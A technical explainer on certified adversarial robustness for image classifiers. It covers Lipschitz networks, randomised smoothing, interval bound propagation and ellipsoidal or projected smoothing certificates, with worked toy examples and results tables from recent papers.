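A stronger attack can lower the robust accuracy measured with PGD or AutoAttack. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal et al., 2018) gives an example with a handwritten 8. PGD with 200 steps and ten restarts failed to change the network's prediction, but an exhaustive search within the same ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 found a perturbation that made the network classify the image as a 2.

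A certificate guarantees that no perturbation in a norm ball, whatever its direction, changes the predicted class. Certification methods can't check infinitely many directions one by one, so they bound how much the classifier's scores can change anywhere in the ball, then check that this is too little to change the class.

A certificate proves that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that a network can be confidently wrong about an image and still have a certificate for it. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and with a certificate at a stated radius. This share is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy.

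### Lipschitz networks

A function is K-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than K times the distance its input moves. For a single score f and ℓ2 distances, a certificate follows in three steps:

1. A perturbation δ changes the score by at most K‖δ‖₂.
2. The class can change only if the score reaches zero, which takes a change of |f(x)|.
3. No perturbation shorter than |f(x)|/K can therefore change the class.

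The toy classifier has the gradient w = (1, 1, 1, 1) everywhere, so K = ‖w‖₂ = 2. An input with a score of 0.4 gets a certified radius of 0.4/2 = 0.2, which equals its margin. This radius holds in every direction because K bounds the slope in the steepest direction.

With several classes, let F be the vector of class scores and L its Lipschitz constant. The gap between the top class y and a rival j is the dot product of F with a vector that has 1 in position y, −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length √2, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the gap changes by at most √2 L‖δ‖₂. The certified radius is

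(F_y(x) − max_{j≠y} F_j(x))/(√2 L).

The √2 allows for the worst case, in which one score falls as fast as the other rises. If the toy classifier returns two class scores, f/2 and −f/2, the gap is 0.4 and L is √2, so the radius is again 0.2. If the scores are f and 0 instead, the gap is still 0.4 but L is 2, so the radius drops to 0.14, even though the classifier predicts the same classes.

### Multiplying layer bounds

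The exact Lipschitz constant of a large network is infeasible to compute, but multiplying the constants of its layers gives an upper bound. The constant of a linear layer is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a perturbation. A ReLU layer has a constant of 1.

This product is usually far too large. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a constant of 2, so the bound for the pair is 4. Together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. With five such pairs in a row, the bound would be 1,024. The product is exact only if the direction each layer stretches most comes out along the direction the next layer stretches most, which rarely happens in trained networks.

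Orthogonal layers avoid the problem. All their singular values are 1, so they have no worst direction, and a stack of them still has a constant of 1. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to train such layers:

- **A penalty.** The training loss includes a multiple of ‖WᵀW − I‖², which pulls each weight matrix W towards orthogonality without quite reaching it.
- **A formula.** Training adjusts a free matrix θ, and the layer uses a matrix computed from it, such as the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ, which is orthogonal for any θ.
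- **The optimiser.** Every training step moves along the set of orthogonal matrices, so the weights never leave it.

LipNeXt, a network that Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled up to two billion parameters, uses the last approach. It also replaces convolutions with shifts, which move some of the features by one position. An ordinary convolution multiplies different waves by different factors, and it preserves all distances only if every factor has size 1. Hu and colleagues prove that this leaves only kernels with a single non-zero weight of 1 or −1, which just shift the image or invert it. (The result needs a kernel much smaller than the image. On an image of two by two pixels, the kernel with weights 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 and −1/2 also preserves distances.)

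Standard transformers do not fit this scheme because their attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* (Juston, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2025) bounds several layers jointly instead of multiplying their constants. It reports accuracy gains of 3 to 13 percent over an earlier layer design, but on tabular data, not images.

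A small Lipschitz constant is of little use if the gaps between scores are small too. Training therefore has to widen the gaps, for example with the loss max(0, √2 Lε − gap), which reaches zero once the image is certified at radius ε. A large gap does not certify robustness unless the Lipschitz constant is known. Brau and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image on which an ordinary ResNet-56 has a gap of 10.2 that vanishes within a distance of about 0.07. On the same image, a 1-Lipschitz network has a certified radius of about 0.24.

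### Certified accuracy under ℓ2

Hu and colleagues reported higher certified accuracy than earlier Lipschitz networks in nearly all their comparisons. The table gives their best results in percent. The radii 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42 are rounded from 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255. They also used synthetic images to train the CIFAR networks, and the two ImageNet rows show results from separate networks.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Radius 0.14 | Radius 0.28 | Radius 0.42 | Radius 1 |
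|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 | – |
| TinyImageNet | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 | – |
| ImageNet, trained for small radii | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – | – |
| ImageNet, trained for large radii | 41.0 | – | – | – | 22.4 |

LipNeXt's gain on ImageNet is much larger at radius 1 than at radius 0.14. At radius 1, the best earlier Lipschitz network in the comparison reached 14.2 percent, and LipNeXt improved on that by about 8 points. At radius 0.14, an earlier network with 86 million parameters, trained with synthetic images, reached 40.7 percent. LipNeXt improved on that by half a point, using more than 20 times as many parameters but no synthetic images.

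These certificates are proved for exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found inputs for which rounding in the network made a certificate false, even though the certifier used exact arithmetic. An attacker who controls the weights can produce false certificates for ordinary test images at standard radii. Brau and colleagues point out that a common way to estimate a layer's largest singular value approaches it from below, so stopping early makes the estimated Lipschitz constant too small and the certified radius too large.

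### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works with any classifier, whereas Lipschitz certificates need a specially built network. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of the input, runs the "base" classifier on many noisy copies, and returns the most common answer. The certificate applies to this majority vote, not to the base classifier.

Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy of x gets the most common class, A, and p_B the probability of the runner-up, B. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the majority vote stays the same for every perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

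R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With only two classes, the proof runs as follows:

1. Move the input by δ. The vote stays A if more than half of the noisy copies of x + δ still get class A.
2. The proof uses no information about the base classifier except p_A, so it has to assume the worst one. When the centre of the noise moves by δ, the points farthest along δ gain the most probability. The worst base classifier gives exactly those points to class B, so its boundary is flat and perpendicular to δ.
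3. Along δ, the noise is normal with standard deviation σ. For class A to have probability p_A around x, this boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(p_A) away from x.
4. After the move, it is σΦ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂ away. Class A keeps its majority as long as this is positive, so R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

With more classes, A's probability falls at most to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), and B's rises at most to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖₂/σ). These bounds are equal when ‖δ‖₂ = R. The direction of δ doesn't affect them, because Gaussian noise of equal strength in every coordinate has the same distribution in every direction.

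For example, suppose σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01. Then Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) is −2.326, so

R = 0.25 × 4.652 ≈ 1.16.

On an image with 150,528 coordinates, noise of this strength has a typical length of 0.5 × 388 = 194, about 167 times the certified radius. The base classifier must tolerate this noise to protect the vote against a much shorter perturbation, so Cohen and colleagues trained it on noisy images.

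Smoothing leaves the toy classifier unchanged, because the noise is as likely to raise the score as to lower it. With σ = 0.2, smoothing adds normally distributed noise to the score, with standard deviation 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. A score of 0.4 stays positive with probability Φ(1) ≈ 0.84, so R = 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. Any σ gives the same R. Cohen and colleagues prove that smoothing certifies the exact margin of every two-class linear classifier.

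The formula provably cannot be improved using only p_A and p_B. For any perturbation longer than R, some base classifier has the same two probabilities at the original input, but its smoothed version predicts a different class at the perturbed input. Certifying a larger or differently shaped region, such as an ellipsoid, requires other noise or more information about the classifier.

Brau and colleagues explain that smoothing is also a Lipschitz method. The probability of a class, once transformed by Φ⁻¹, changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, however irregular the base classifier is. The difference between two classes' transformed probabilities therefore changes by at most 2/σ per unit of distance, and dividing this difference by 2/σ gives R.

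### Sampling error and cost

For a neural network, the only practical way to find p_A is to sample. Cohen and colleagues certify an image in four steps:

1. Run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies, and take the most common answer as A.
2. Run it on 100,000 new copies, and count how many get class A.
3. Compute a Clopper–Pearson lower bound on p_A that holds with 99.9 percent confidence.
4. If the bound is above one half, put it in place of p_A and return σΦ⁻¹(p_A) as the radius. Otherwise, give no certificate.

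Each certificate has at most a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong. If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies get class A, the lower bound is about 0.989, and the radius in the example falls from 1.16 to about 1.145. If there are only 1,000 copies and 990 get class A, the radius falls to about 0.99.

Sampling also limits the radius even when the classifier gives every copy the same label. The lower bound on p_A is then 0.001^(1/n) for n copies, which gives a radius of at most 3.8σ for 100,000 copies. Raising the limit to 5σ would take about 24 million copies.

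Certifying one ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. At that rate, certifying all 50,000 validation images would take over 1,500 GPU-hours, according to *RRISE* (2026). Prediction without a certificate took only 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies of the image, though the method declined to answer for 12 percent of images. A Lipschitz network produces both the answer and the certificate in a single run.

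As early as 2019, smoothing had better certified accuracy than LipNeXt on ImageNet at large radii. Cohen and colleagues certified 37 percent of 500 test images at radius 1, with a clean accuracy of 57 percent. LipNeXt certified 22.4 percent at that radius, with a clean accuracy of 41.0 percent. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that later smoothing methods improved further by using diffusion models to remove noise before classification. They argue for Lipschitz networks because these are faster and their guarantees carry no chance of sampling error.

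### Bound propagation

Bound propagation is the main approach for ℓ∞ budgets. Its cheapest form, interval bound propagation, follows a range of values for each coordinate through the network. An ℓ∞ budget of ε gives every pixel a range with centre xᵢ and half-width ε. Gowal and colleagues use two rules:

- A linear layer Wx + b turns the centres μ into Wμ + b and the half-widths r into |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights.
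- A ReLU applies to both ends of each range, so a negative end becomes zero.

In this example, the four-pixel input with a score of 0.4 has equal first and second pixels, and ε is 0.05. A linear layer has two units, one that computes the toy score and one that subtracts the second pixel from the first. The final score is the first unit minus the second, after a ReLU.

| Stage | First unit | Second unit |
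|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0.4 | 0 |
| Half-width | 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 | 2 × 0.05 = 0.1 |
| Range after the linear layer | 0.2 to 0.6 | −0.1 to 0.1 |
| Range after the ReLU | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.1 |

The final score is at least 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, so the input is certified. The true minimum is 0.2. The bound is lower because it combines the smallest value of the first unit with the largest value of the second, and no single image produces both. The first unit is smallest when the first pixel is dark, and the second is largest when that pixel is bright. Interval bounds certify this small network up to a budget of 0.067, although it is robust up to 0.1.

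The ranges form a box with edges along the coordinate axes. A linear layer usually tilts or skews this box, and the method encloses it in a new axis-aligned box, which adds points that the layer cannot produce. Suppose a Hadamard transform and its inverse precede the toy classifier. They cancel, so every answer stays the same. But each has weights of ±1/2, which double all the half-widths, from ε to 2ε and then to 4ε. The certified ℓ∞ budget therefore falls from 0.1, the exact value, to 0.025.

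Tighter methods track how the coordinates depend on one another. Branch-and-bound verifiers also split the problem into cases by whether each ReLU is on or off, and can in principle give an exact answer. But exact verification is NP-complete, as De Palma (2026) notes in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, and its running time can grow exponentially with network size.

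### Training for interval bounds

Interval bounds take about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network, so they are practical to use in training. Training on them makes the network's interval bounds tight. Methods that compute tighter bounds give worse results when used for training, apparently because their losses change less smoothly as the weights change. But training on interval bounds alone lowers clean accuracy, so recent methods combine them with adversarial training.

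Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, start from an adversarially trained "teacher" network. They train a second network with the loss

(1 − α) × (mismatch with the teacher) + α × (loss at the interval bounds).

The mismatch is between the teacher's class probabilities on the clean image and the new network's probabilities on a PGD-perturbed one. The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. A branch-and-bound verifier then certifies the trained network. The table gives the results in percent.

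| Dataset | ℓ∞ budget | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.25 | 98.53 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.85 | 93.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 79.21 | 65.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 53.69 | 35.84 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 40.06 | 28.19 |

These are the highest certified accuracies for ReLU networks in the paper's comparison. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, SortNet, an older design that is 1-Lipschitz by construction, does better, with 40.39 percent certified and 54.84 percent clean accuracy.

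Certification depends heavily on training, as the results for the teachers show. At 8/255, the CIFAR-10 teacher has a clean accuracy of 73.55 percent and an accuracy of 41.99 percent under AutoAttack, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within its 1,000-second limit. The teacher may well be robust on many images, but its bounds are too loose to prove it.

### From ℓ2 to ℓ∞

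An ℓ2 certificate also covers an ℓ∞ budget, but a much smaller one. If no coordinate changes by more than ε, the squared changes add up to at most dε², so the perturbation has an ℓ2 length of at most ε√d. A certified ℓ2 radius of R therefore covers every perturbation within an ℓ∞ budget of

R/√d.

This is the largest cube that fits inside the ball. The cube's corners touch the ball's surface and are √d times as far from the centre as its faces.

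On CIFAR-10, √d is about 55, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.42 covers ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 1.95/255. LipNeXt's certified accuracy of 55.8 percent at that radius can therefore be compared with the 65.08 percent that Melis and colleagues certified at 2/255. LipNeXt has higher clean accuracy, 92.7 percent compared with 79.21, but its training data included synthetic images. Covering 8/255 would take an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, four times the largest CIFAR-10 radius in Hu and colleagues' results. For a colour image 224 pixels wide, √d is 388, and an ℓ2 radius of 1 covers only 0.66/255.

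How much the conversion loses depends on the classifier. An ℓ2 radius of 0.2 on four pixels converts to an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. This equals the ℓ∞ margin of the toy classifier, but is only half the margin of a classifier that has the same ℓ2 radius and depends on a single pixel. The radius alone does not show whether the classifier is sensitive towards the corners of the cube or its faces.

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that used such norm inequalities to obtain state-of-the-art ℓ∞ certificates from Gaussian smoothing. Higher resolution need not make these converted certificates worse. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images remain recognisable under stronger noise. For example, averaging two-by-two blocks of pixels halves the noise, so an image with twice the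 width and height can tolerate twice the σ if the class is still clear in the smaller version. R and √d then both double, so R/√d stays the same.

An ℓ∞ certificate for a budget of ε also covers the ℓ2 ball of radius ε, because no coordinate can change by more than the perturbation's ℓ2 norm. A certificate for a budget of 8/255 therefore covers an ℓ2 radius of about 0.03, less than a quarter of the smallest radius in Hu and colleagues' tests.

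The ℓ2 ball is the same in every orthonormal basis, so for inputs of dimension d, a certified ℓ2 radius of R also covers an ℓ∞ ball of radius R/√d in pixels, DCT coordinates or any other orthonormal basis, whereas an interval certificate for pixels covers only an ℓ∞ ball in pixel coordinates.

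## Certificates shaped to particular directions

A certified ball cannot extend past the nearest decision boundary, so one sensitive direction limits how far it reaches in every other direction. For the toy input with a score of 0.4, an ℓ2 certificate stops at 0.2, even in the three directions that never change the score. Randomised smoothing can certify a region that reaches farther along harmless directions if it adds stronger noise there.

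### From a ball to an ellipsoid

Suppose the noise is normally distributed with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. Rescaling the input reduces this case to ordinary smoothing:

1. Let A be the symmetric square root of Σ, so that AA = Σ, and write the input as x = Au.
2. Adding the shaped noise to x is the same as adding noise with standard deviation 1 to every coordinate of u.
3. The ordinary certificate with σ = 1 therefore applies to u. The majority vote stays the same if u moves by at most r = ½(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).
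4. A perturbation δ of the image moves u by A⁻¹δ, which has a squared length of δᵀΣ⁻¹δ.

The vote therefore holds for every perturbation with

δᵀΣ⁻¹δ ≤ r².

This region is an ellipsoid whose axes lie along the eigenvectors of Σ. Along an axis where the noise has standard deviation s, the ellipsoid extends a distance rs from its center, called a semi-axis. If the noise is equal in every direction, the region is the usual ball.

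On the toy classifier, shaped noise changes the score by a normally distributed amount, and r is 0.4 divided by the standard deviation of that change. The table compares three kinds of noise.

| Noise | Standard deviation of the score | r | Semi-axes | Volume relative to the ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 in every direction | 0.2 | 2 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 1 |
| 0.1 along w, 0.3 along the other Hadamard axes | 0.2 | 2 | 0.2, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 27 |
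| 0.3 on the first pixel, 0.1 on the others | 0.35 | 1.15 | 0.35, 0.12, 0.12, 0.12 | 1/3 |

Stronger noise along the other three Hadamard axes does not lower r, because it never changes the score. Increasing that noise further would lengthen the ellipsoid without limit. Stronger noise on the first pixel does change the score, which lowers r and shortens the other three semi-axes. Any unequal noise on the individual pixels gives this classifier a smaller certified volume than equal noise does. The benefit of shaped noise therefore depends on choosing axes that separate the directions that don't affect the score from the one that does.

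### Volume and the worst direction

Ellipsoids can differ in shape, so a single radius is not enough to compare them. *ANCER* (Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues, 2021) calls one certificate superior to another if its region contains the other's. It also compares volumes using a "proxy radius", the radius of a ball with the same volume as the ellipsoid, which equals the geometric mean of the semi-axes. The proxy radii for the three rows of the table are 0.2, 0.46 and 0.15.

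One certified region can have a larger volume than another but a smaller worst-case radius, which for an ellipsoid is the length of its shortest semi-axis. Suppose a CIFAR-10 ellipsoid has one semi-axis of 0.01 and 3,071 of 0.51. Its volume is far larger than that of a ball of radius 0.5, but the ellipsoid does not cover a perturbation of length 0.02 along the short axis. In high dimensions, small differences in semi-axis length also produce very large differences in volume. Lengthening every semi-axis of a CIFAR-10 ellipsoid by 10 percent multiplies its volume by about 10¹²⁷.

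### Choosing the noise for each image

Eiras and colleagues choose a separate noise level for every pixel of every image. Their method, ANCER, works as follows:

1. Find the equal noise level that gives the image the largest certified ball.
2. Adjust the individual pixels' noise levels over 100 optimisation steps to increase the proxy radius, estimating r at each step from 100 noisy copies.
3. During this search, penalise ellipsoids that would not contain the ball from step 1.
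4. Certify the result with new noisy copies, as in ordinary smoothing.

The table gives average radii over the test images, with a radius of zero for misclassified images. The ℓ2 rows are for networks trained with Gaussian noise, following Cohen and colleagues. The ℓ1 rows are for uniform noise, which gives a certified region shaped like a stretched diamond.

| | Radius, same noise for all images | Radius, equal noise chosen per image | Radius, ANCER | Proxy radius, ANCER |
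|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 0.722 | 1.117 | 1.449 | 1.772 |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 | 1.098 | 1.234 | 1.810 | 1.981 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ1 | 0.775 | 0.946 | 0.980 | 1.104 |
| ImageNet, ℓ1 | 0.683 | 0.729 | 0.730 | 1.513 |

For ℓ1 on ImageNet, ANCER doubled the proxy radius but hardly changed the worst-case radius. For ℓ2, the worst-case radius grew substantially. The average proxy radius was only 9 to 22 percent larger than the worst-case radius, so these ellipsoids were not very elongated. Certifying an ImageNet image took 147 seconds with ANCER, compared with 109.5 seconds for ordinary smoothing.

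ANCER can stretch its ellipsoids only along the pixel axes, which would not help on the toy classifier. A full covariance matrix would allow any axes, but for an image with 150,528 coordinates it would have over 22 billion entries. *RANCER* (Rumezhak et al., 2023) extends the method to rotated ellipsoids and reports better results on CIFAR-10.

### When the noise depends on the input

The proof of the ellipsoid certificate assumes that the classifier uses the same noise for the original and the perturbed image. If the noise depends on the image, an attacker who changes the image also changes the noise.

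Even a small change in the noise level can invalidate the proof. On CIFAR-10, noise with standard deviation 0.5 has a typical length of 27.7, which varies by only about 0.35. At a standard deviation of 0.47, the typical length is 26.1. Nearly all samples from the two noise levels therefore lie in different thin shells, and a base classifier could give a different answer in each.

Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (*Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, 2021) calculated how close the noise levels for the original and perturbed images must be for a certificate to be possible. When p_A, the probability that the base classifier assigns the top class to a noisy copy of the original image, is 0.999, a CIFAR-10 certificate is impossible if the perturbed image's noise level is below 95.3 percent of the original's, however short the perturbation. For ImageNet the limit is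 99.4 percent. The levels must be even closer to certify perturbations of a useful length.

There are several ways to keep the certificate valid:

- **Fixed noise.** The classifier uses the same Σ for every image. Σ can be learned from training data, as long as it does not change at test time.
- **Slowly varying noise.** Súkeník and colleagues derive certificates for noise levels that change slowly enough from one input to the next.
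- **A memory.** ANCER records the images it has certified, along with their regions and noise, so that later answers stay consistent with earlier certificates. In its reported results, it declines to answer when two regions overlap.

Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, object that the memory makes the classifier's answers depend on the order in which images arrive, so it is unclear which classifier the certificate describes. Eiras and colleagues acknowledge this dependence, but found few overlaps and almost no effect on their results. Each new prediction also takes longer as the memory grows.

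### Learned noise generators

Hong and Hong (2022), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Anisotropic Randomized Smoothing*, replace the per-image search with a small convolutional network that takes an image and returns a noise mean and a noise level for every pixel. They train it together with the classifier, using one loss for classifying noisy images correctly, one for keeping the smallest noise level near a target, and one for keeping the means small. They report the radius of the ball inside the ellipsoid, which is r times the smallest noise level.

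The means do not appear in this formula, because shifting the noise by a constant does not affect the proof. They can still raise the certified radius by moving noisy images away from the decision boundary, which increases p_A.

Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, extend this approach to other norms and kinds of noise. If equal noise certifies every perturbation with ‖δ‖_p ≤ R, rescaling that noise by an invertible matrix A certifies every perturbation with ‖A⁻¹δ‖_p ≤ R. They say this gives tighter certificates than ANCER's proof, which bounds a Lipschitz constant, but the two formulas are the same for Gaussian noise.

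They compare three ways of choosing the noise levels:

- A fixed pattern adds less noise at the centre of the image than at its edges.
- A network learns one map of noise means and levels for the whole dataset.
- A network produces a new map of means and levels for each image.

The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly with at least the stated ℓ2 radius. The results for Hong and colleagues' method are from the version that uses a new map for each image.

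| Method | CIFAR-10, radius 1 | CIFAR-10, radius 2 | ImageNet, radius 1 | ImageNet, radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal noise (Cohen and colleagues) | 22 | 7 | 37 | 19 |
| ANCER, same kind of training | 53 | 17 | 62 | 42 |
| Hong and Hong | 55 | 36 | 49 | 39 |
| Hong and colleagues | 77 | 68 | 58 | 50 |

The guarantees in the last two rows do not cover the classifier as it would be used. Hong and colleagues prove that the answer stays the same if the noise is fixed at the values generated for the clean image. But an attacker submits only the perturbed image, and the prediction procedure generates its noise from that image. Hong and Hong's method also generates noise from each input, and it has no memory to keep its answers consistent.

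The toy classifier shows how large the error can be. Suppose a generator adds 1 to every pixel when the score is positive and subtracts 1 when it is negative. This raises the score of the input from 0.4 to 4.4, so the frozen-noise certificate has a radius of 4.4/2 = 2.2. The classifier's true margin is still 0.2, because darkening every pixel by slightly more than 0.1 makes the original score negative, which causes the generator to subtract 1 instead and changes the answer.

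This example does not prove that the reported certificates are false, but the trained generators have the same freedom. Hong and colleagues observe that their generator produces large means to compensate for strong noise. A direct test would be to attack the generator and classifier together within the certified ball. Hong and Hong attacked images before certifying them, but with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, which on ImageNet allows perturbations with an ℓ2 length of up to about 24, far beyond the certified radii.

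The fixed pattern and the dataset-wide map do not have this problem, but their gains are smaller. Hong and colleagues found that the dataset-wide map increased radius-based certified accuracy slightly and volume-based certified accuracy greatly. The fixed pattern lowered radius-based certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

### Projecting before classification

A classifier can also be made to ignore some directions completely. Pfrommer and colleagues compute the principal components of the training images and keep the p with the most variance. Their classifier works as follows:

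1. Reduce the image to its p coordinates along these components.
2. Add Gaussian noise to those coordinates.
3. Turn the noisy coordinates back into an image and classify it.
4. Repeat with new noise and take a majority vote.

If the vote has a certified radius R in the p coordinates, its result stays the same for every perturbation whose projection onto the kept components has length at most R, however large the perturbation is in the discarded directions. For the toy classifier, keeping only the direction along w leaves every answer unchanged. The certificate then covers any perturbation that changes the score by less than 0.4, with no limit on its size in the other three directions.

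Ordinary networks are vulnerable along the discarded directions. Pfrommer and colleagues confined a PGD attack to the components discarded when keeping 99 percent of the variance in CIFAR-10. These components contribute little to the picture, but with roughly four times the ℓ∞ budget, the confined attack succeeded about as often as unrestricted PGD. Random noise of the same size was much less effective. Bhagoji and colleagues had earlier used a similar projection as a defence, but without a certificate.

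The table compares certified volumes. An unlimited region has infinite volume, so Pfrommer and colleagues count only the part inside the cube of possible pixel values, and they use a lower bound on that part's volume.

| | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 median volume | SVHN accuracy | SVHN median volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected smoothing | 85.8% | 10⁻³¹⁷⁵ | 91.4% | 10⁻¹⁵⁷⁸ |
| Ordinary smoothing | 87.8% | 10⁻⁴³⁷⁷ | 92.6% | 10⁻⁴²⁸⁰ |
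| ANCER without its memory | 87.4% | 10⁻³⁸⁸¹ | 91.2% | 10⁻⁴⁰³¹ |

On CIFAR-10, projection increases the volume by a factor of 10¹²⁰², but over 3,072 dimensions this is equivalent to making every semi-axis about 2.5 times as long. The comparison favors ANCER, because its certificates are not valid without the memory. The certified radii in the kept directions were similar to those of ordinary smoothing, so the gain comes from the discarded directions.

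Projection does not invalidate the certificate, because the classifier applies the same projection to every input. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, show that discarding some of the noisy copies is riskier. If a system discards 90 percent of its noisy copies and the classifier assigns 90 percent of the rest to one class, that class has only 9 percent of all the copies, and the smoothing proof applies to this 9 percent share.

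In one example, the input is the number −0.1, the noise has standard deviation 1, and the system keeps only noisy values below −1 or above 1. It classifies the input by which side has more kept values. Calculating the certified radius from each side's share of the kept values gives 0.19, which is too large because the decision boundary is only 0.1 away. Calculating it from each side's share of all the values, including the discarded ones, gives exactly 0.1. Using shares of the kept values is safe if the kept region is fixed and convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

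### Certificates in the DCT basis

Awasthi and colleagues had already combined projection with smoothing in their July 2020 work on low-rank representations. They kept 200 principal components per colour channel, or 600 of the 3,072 dimensions in CIFAR-10. Noise in a k-dimensional subspace has a typical length of σ√k, so σ can increase by a factor of √(3,072/600) ≈ 2.3 without making the noise longer. The best factor in their tests was about half that, which made σ only about 13 percent larger than without the projection.

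They report only the ball inside the certified region, so their improvement is in the worst-case radius and not just the volume. At an ℓ2 radius of 1, they certified at least 35 percent of CIFAR-10 images with a clean accuracy of about 65 percent. The earlier smoothing method they built on reached the same certified accuracy with a clean accuracy of about 50 percent. At very small radii, the projection slightly lowered certified accuracy.

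Projection also helps turn an ℓ2 certificate into an ℓ∞ certificate. The usual conversion divides the radius by √d, but if the classifier ignores everything outside a subspace, only the perturbation's projected length matters. Let Π be the matrix that projects onto that subspace. An ℓ2 radius of R then covers an ℓ∞ budget of

R/‖Π‖_{∞→2},

where ‖Π‖_{∞→2} is the greatest length that Πδ can have when no coordinate of δ exceeds 1. For a k-dimensional subspace, this number is between √k and √d, depending on the basis.

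On the toy classifier, let Π project onto w. In Hadamard coordinates, Π keeps only the first coordinate, so the greatest projected length is 1. The ℓ2 radius of 0.2 then covers a Hadamard ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, which is the exact margin, while the usual conversion would give only 0.1. In pixel coordinates, the greatest projected length is 2, so the budget is 0.1, which is also the exact margin.

For photographs, Awasthi and colleagues worked in the DCT basis, where a few waves hold most of an image's content:

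1. Search for a projection that preserves the images well and has few large DCT coefficients per direction, since such projections tend to have a small ‖Π‖_{∞→2}.
2. Compute an upper bound on this number. An underestimate would make the certificate false, and finding the exact value is NP-hard, so they solve an easier problem whose answer is never too small and at most about 25 percent too large.
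3. Train and smooth the classifier with the projection in front of it.
4. Divide each certified ℓ2 radius by the upper bound.

On CIFAR-10, the upper bound was 30.22, compared with √3,072 ≈ 55.4 without a projection. An ℓ2 radius of 1 therefore covers a DCT budget of 0.033 instead of 0.018. The network's certified accuracy under DCT ℓ∞ budgets was clearly higher than the earlier method's across a range of training settings.

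### Noise shaped by similar images

Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, shape the noise to match natural variation. For each image, they compute the covariance matrix of its 500 nearest neighbours in the training data and use this matrix, multiplied by σ², as Σ. The certificate covers larger perturbations in directions where similar images differ a lot.

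One experiment used a network that detects smiles in photographs of faces. With σ = 0.02, certified accuracy was 93 percent for equal noise and 92 percent for shaped noise. With σ = 0.5, it was 45 percent for equal noise and 92 percent for shaped noise. The experiment used 100 test images, and the network was not retrained to handle noise. The same σ also produces different amounts of noise in the two methods. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, their variance is at most about 1/4, so the shaped noise is at most about half as long as the equal noise. Much of the difference in accuracy could therefore come from the shaped noise being weaker.

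The certified region is also flat, because the covariance of 500 images has at most 499 directions with any variance and the ellipsoid has no width in the others. The ellipsoid therefore contains no ℓ2 ball and does not cover a perturbation with even a tiny component outside those directions. Projected smoothing covers perturbations of any size in the directions it discards because its classifier ignores them, but this network can still respond to directions that receive no noise. The noise also stays fixed at the original image, so the guarantee does not apply to a classifier that finds new neighbours for each perturbed image. Niazi and colleagues intend the certificate for natural changes rather than adversarial ones.

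## Testing one classifier with noise, attacks and certificates together

A certificate and an attack bound the same distance from opposite sides. If both concern the same classifier, input, norm and set of directions, then

certified radius ≤ margin ≤ length of the shortest successful attack.

The first inequality holds because a certificate rules out any class change within its radius. The second holds because a successful perturbation crosses the boundary. For the toy input with a score of 0.4, the Lipschitz certificate gives a radius of 0.2 and DeepFool's perturbation, including its 2 percent overshoot, has length 0.204, so the margin must lie between 0.2 and 0.204.

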